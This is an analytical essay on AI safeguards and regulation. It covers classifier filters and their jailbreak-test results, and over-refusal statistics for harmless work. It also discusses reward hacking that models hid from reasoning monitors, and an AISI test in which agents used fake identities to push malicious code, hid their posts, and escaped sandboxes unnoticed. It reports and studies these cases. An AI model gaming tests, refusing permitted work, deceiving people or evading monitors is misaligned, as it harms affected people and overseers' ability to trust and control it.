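Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company made the first version:

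1. Staff write a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the filter should allow and block. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without safety training writes sample requests and answers for each category.
3. Software multiplies the samples by translating them, rewording them and adding known "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting around safeguards.
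4. The developers fine-tune two language models on these samples and on a stock of harmless text. One judges requests. The other judges the answer as the main model writes it, and can stop it in mid-sentence.

If the rules change, staff can edit the list and generate new samples without retraining the main model. A regulator could also read the list, but it records what the company wanted the filter to learn, which may differ from what the filter learned.

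Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of a classifier-based filter. For the first, they invited 405 people to find a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, with a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody succeeded in more than 3,000 hours of trying, though some people extracted part of the information. This version also refused many harmless requests. The second version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Because the human test used the first version, it is only indirect evidence about the second, which is the one people would want to use.

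*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a successor that judges each answer together with the request, because some answers make sense only in light of the question. To save computing power, the system works in two stages. A "probe", a simple formula applied to numbers the main model has already calculated, checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a full classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

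In the table below, a serious success is an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Serious successes | Attempts | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer judged together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
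| Final system, with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in cost is impressive. If the older design still added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the final system would add less than 1%. The other gains are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare their flag rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own copy of the older design flagged only 0.073%, so most of that improvement did not come from the new design. They base the claim that the final system is harder to beat on one success in 198,000 attempts. If it were as easy to beat as the older one, that many attempts would produce 3.7 successes on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none.

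Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but outsiders have tested such filters too. Using automated tools and a lot of effort, experts working outside the company's reward scheme found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject, for the two-stage system without the probe. In February 2026, AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government summary of AISI's earlier findings, reports that its testers needed several hours to find such jailbreaks, up from minutes for the previous generation of models, but still got past the safeguards of every system they tried. Good filters make misuse slower and harder, which will stop many people, but no developer could comply with a law that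 required them to stop everyone.

Weapons chemistry is also easier to filter than nudification. A filter can detect a request for a nude version of a colleague's picture, but not whether the colleague consented, so it has to either block all such edits of real people or let some abuse through. Neither of Anthropic's papers tested images.

Only a firm with access to the model's internal calculations can use the probe. A business that rents a model over the internet has to rely on the developer or pay for a separate classifier. The cheapest output filter is therefore available only if the duty falls on the developer or the developer shares the probe's results.

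### How often filters stop harmless work

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, which makes the filters' drawbacks easier to see. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable is open to the public and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos has looser ones and organisations must apply for access to it.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company admitted that it had tuned them conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The user then gets an answer from a weaker model, which is a milder penalty than a refusal.

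The 5% figure is a share of sessions and the 0.05% figure is a share of requests, so they can't be compared directly. If a session contains 50 requests and each has a 0.1% chance of triggering the filter, about 4.9% of sessions will trigger it at least once. Fable's safeguards also cover cybersecurity, where harmless and harmful work look much alike because a security hole has to be found before anyone can repair or exploit it.

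By September, Anthropic had reduced the number of wrongful blocks. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the company still expected to block some benign uses, and it had chosen a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points to a footnote reporting that the cybersecurity safeguards lowered the score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, by 5.1 points. The affected tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity. Since Fable and Mythos share the same parameters, this drop is a fairly clean measurement of over-refusal.

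Vetted access to Mythos is a partial remedy. If the public version keeps blocking a virologist, they can apply for the looser one, whereas someone whose video is wrongly removed has to object afterwards. But vetting favours people with an employer and paperwork over students and amateurs.

None of these traffic figures, including the 0.05% and the "less than 5%", separates wrongful blocks from correct ones. To estimate the share of wrongful blocks, someone would have to read a sample of blocked requests, much as Urban and colleagues read a sample of copyright notices. A regulator could require companies to do this and publish the result.

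### Why most blocks can be wrong

Harmful requests are rare on most services, so even an accurate filter can be wrong most of the time when it blocks something. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the others. It stops

100 × 0.95 = 95 harmful requests

and

999,900 × 0.004 ≈ 4,000 harmless ones.

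Only 95 of about 4,095 blocks are correct, or 2.3%. More generally, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the filter catches and *w* the share of harmless requests that it blocks, the share of blocks that are correct is

*hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *h*)*w*).

The next table shows how much this depends on *h*, with *r* held at 95%. The last column uses 0.05% as an upper limit on wrongful blocks by Anthropic's 2026 system, because that is the total share of traffic the system flagged.

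| Harmful requests per million | Correct blocks if *w* = 0.4% | Correct blocks if *w* = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 19% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 71% | 95% |

A much larger share of the same filter's blocks can therefore be correct on a site that attracts abusers than on a homework helper. If a law required, say, 90% of blocks to be correct, the company running the homework helper could comply only by blocking almost nothing.

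A filter can be worth using even if most of the requests it blocks are harmless. In the main example, it blocks 42 harmless requests for each harmful one. If we value the annoyance of a wrongful block at $1, the filter is worthwhile when the average harmful request it blocks would do more than $42 of damage. It is clearly worthwhile if those requests are for help with a nerve agent, but not if they are for rude limericks.

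The average also doesn't show which users are affected. If chemists sent 1% of the requests and received all the wrongful blocks, the filter would stop 40% of their requests and wrongly block nobody else. Real filters are unlikely to be that uneven, but a company that reports only an average could conceal a serious problem for one profession.

Complaint systems have an advantage over filters because someone has already identified the item. Urban and colleagues found no visible fault in nearly three-quarters of copyright takedown requests. A filter has to find the harmful requests among everything users ask. But it can act before the harm occurs, and its mistakes are usually less serious. A user can often rephrase a blocked question in a minute, while a wrongly removed video may stay down for two weeks or permanently.

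Anthropic searched its own records for much rarer events, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests that were supposed to be offline. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those and found four incidents, all of which the company already knew about.

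That is one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. The first step flagged transcripts for internet access, not for harm, so the 9.2 million were not false accusations. But with that many transcripts to sort, the second step has to be very accurate. If it had wrongly reported one transcript in a thousand as an incident, staff would have had to check 9,200 cases to find four.

### Training a model to satisfy the checker

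Under an output rule, developers can use filters, or they can train the model until the checker stops flagging it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can check this text for signs of problems.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when developers also train on those signs. They trained a model on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat, for example by making a program exit early so that it appeared to pass its tests. The model often stated its plan to cheat in its written reasoning. A second model that read the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the first model whenever its reasoning revealed cheating. The model stopped stating such plans, but much of the cheating continued.

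With less of this training, though, the model cheated less and solved more tasks properly than it did without the penalty. A developer who refused ever to train against a checker could therefore miss a real benefit. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the incriminating passages disappear both when a model stops cheating and when it only stops writing about it. To tell these apart, a developer needs a separate check that isn't used in training, such as having people read a sample of the code.

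The penalty in this experiment applied to the reasoning, which is why Baker and colleagues advised developers to leave the reasoning alone. An output duty would apply to the answer, but it may still distort the reasoning. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025), Drori and colleagues trained models against checkers that saw only the answers, and the reasoning still sometimes became misleading. One cause is that a model trained to write harmless-looking answers may start writing harmless-looking reasoning as well. The other is that harmless-looking reasoning tends to come before answers the checker approves, so training reinforces both. The researchers also found two changes to the training method that reduced the problem.

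Newer models may need less written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes.

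Recent models were also better at leaving a given subject out of their reasoning when the testers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the testers asked for the omissions, these results measure ability and don't estimate how often models do this in ordinary use.

A separate filter avoids most of this difficulty as long as the developer doesn't train the model against it. A law could let companies choose their methods but require them to disclose which checkers they used in training, so that a regulator would know not to rely on the same ones.

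### Models that nobody filters

Output duties have little effect on open-weight models. Developers can filter the training data instead, but AISI found in October 2026 that this protection does not necessarily survive fine-tuning in open-weight protein models.

The delay before a capability becomes available without filters is getting shorter, at least in cybersecurity. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A filter on a hosted service may therefore give defenders about half a year to prepare. That time is useful, but a law that relied on output filters alone would provide no protection afterwards.

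### Agents that act

Output duties assume that a model produces something for a person to read or view, and that there is time to check it first. An AI agent also runs programs, opens accounts and sends messages, and it may take thousands of steps without anyone watching.

In July 2026, AISI was testing seven models on a security exercise in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

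In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, where programmers share and review code. It created several false identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, and when somebody challenged its earlier posts, it edited them to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

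The behaviour began on 25 July. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the agents, and AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on the 28th, when general network monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a service that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff shut everything down within an hour.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, so this was not a test of a commercial product. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible by permitted means. Filters might have stopped some of what followed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of 43 for Mythos 5, or 21%, but this is a poor estimate of how often the model would do the same elsewhere. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions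 on GitHub that later agents found and used.

The incident is still good evidence of what an output filter would have to recognise. A message asking a maintainer to approve code is ordinary, but this one was wrong because the identity behind it was false. A filter that judged messages one at a time would probably miss that. A complaint duty would do no better, since the maintainer could not know which company's model was behind the accounts.

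Companies can respond by monitoring whole sequences of actions and stopping the agent before the next one. AISI tested how well this works by asking models to break out of simulated "sandboxes", isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach. The monitor had access to the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. Even so, the trend is bad for anyone who wants to rely on monitoring alone.

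#### What a model answers and what it does

AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 had treated the maintainer as part of the exercise. The agent's notes were contradictory. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent reasoned that GitHub was "genuinely real", but it still treated the developers as part of the test.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation with simulated tools so that nothing could reach the real internet. Long tasks overflow a model's working memory, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers edited that summary just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or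 asked it about the situation.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

Five of the other six models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depended on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. Either result is a serious problem for a regulator who tests safety by asking questions, because a model can give all the right answers and then behave differently in the middle of a long task.

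### Tests that a model recognises

The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack at all. Better training may be the reason, but its reasoning also included more frequent references to the possibility that it might be in a safety test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation matters more. Newer models do not always behave better. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

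AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

To see why this matters, suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when its reasoning raises the possibility of a test, and in 20% of cases when it doesn't. With suspicion in 96% of cases, testers would measure

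0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20% ≈ 1.8%.

If the model never suspected a test in ordinary use, the real rate would be 20%, about eleven times what the testers saw. These rates are invented, and the true difference could be zero, because a model can mention the possibility of a test without changing its behavior.

Anthropic has examined models' internal activity to try to measure whether suspecting a test affects their behaviour. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, it connected awareness of being tested with a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company does not report whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of this awareness.

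The correction might even go the other way. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks on the maintainer by claiming that he was simulated, so a model may behave worse when it treats a situation as unreal. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking misconduct in a test seriously even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation, especially since some models write the same thing during real use. Good conduct is harder to interpret when a model suspects a test, because the suspicion may have caused it.

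Evidence about separate filters is less vulnerable to this problem. Anthropic measured the 0.05% flag rate on a month of its customers' real requests, not on test scenarios. The closest equivalent for the model's own behaviour would be a systematic review of what agents do for real customers. Such a review would need detailed records of people's work, which a company would have to protect, and it could find a harmful action only after the agent had taken it.
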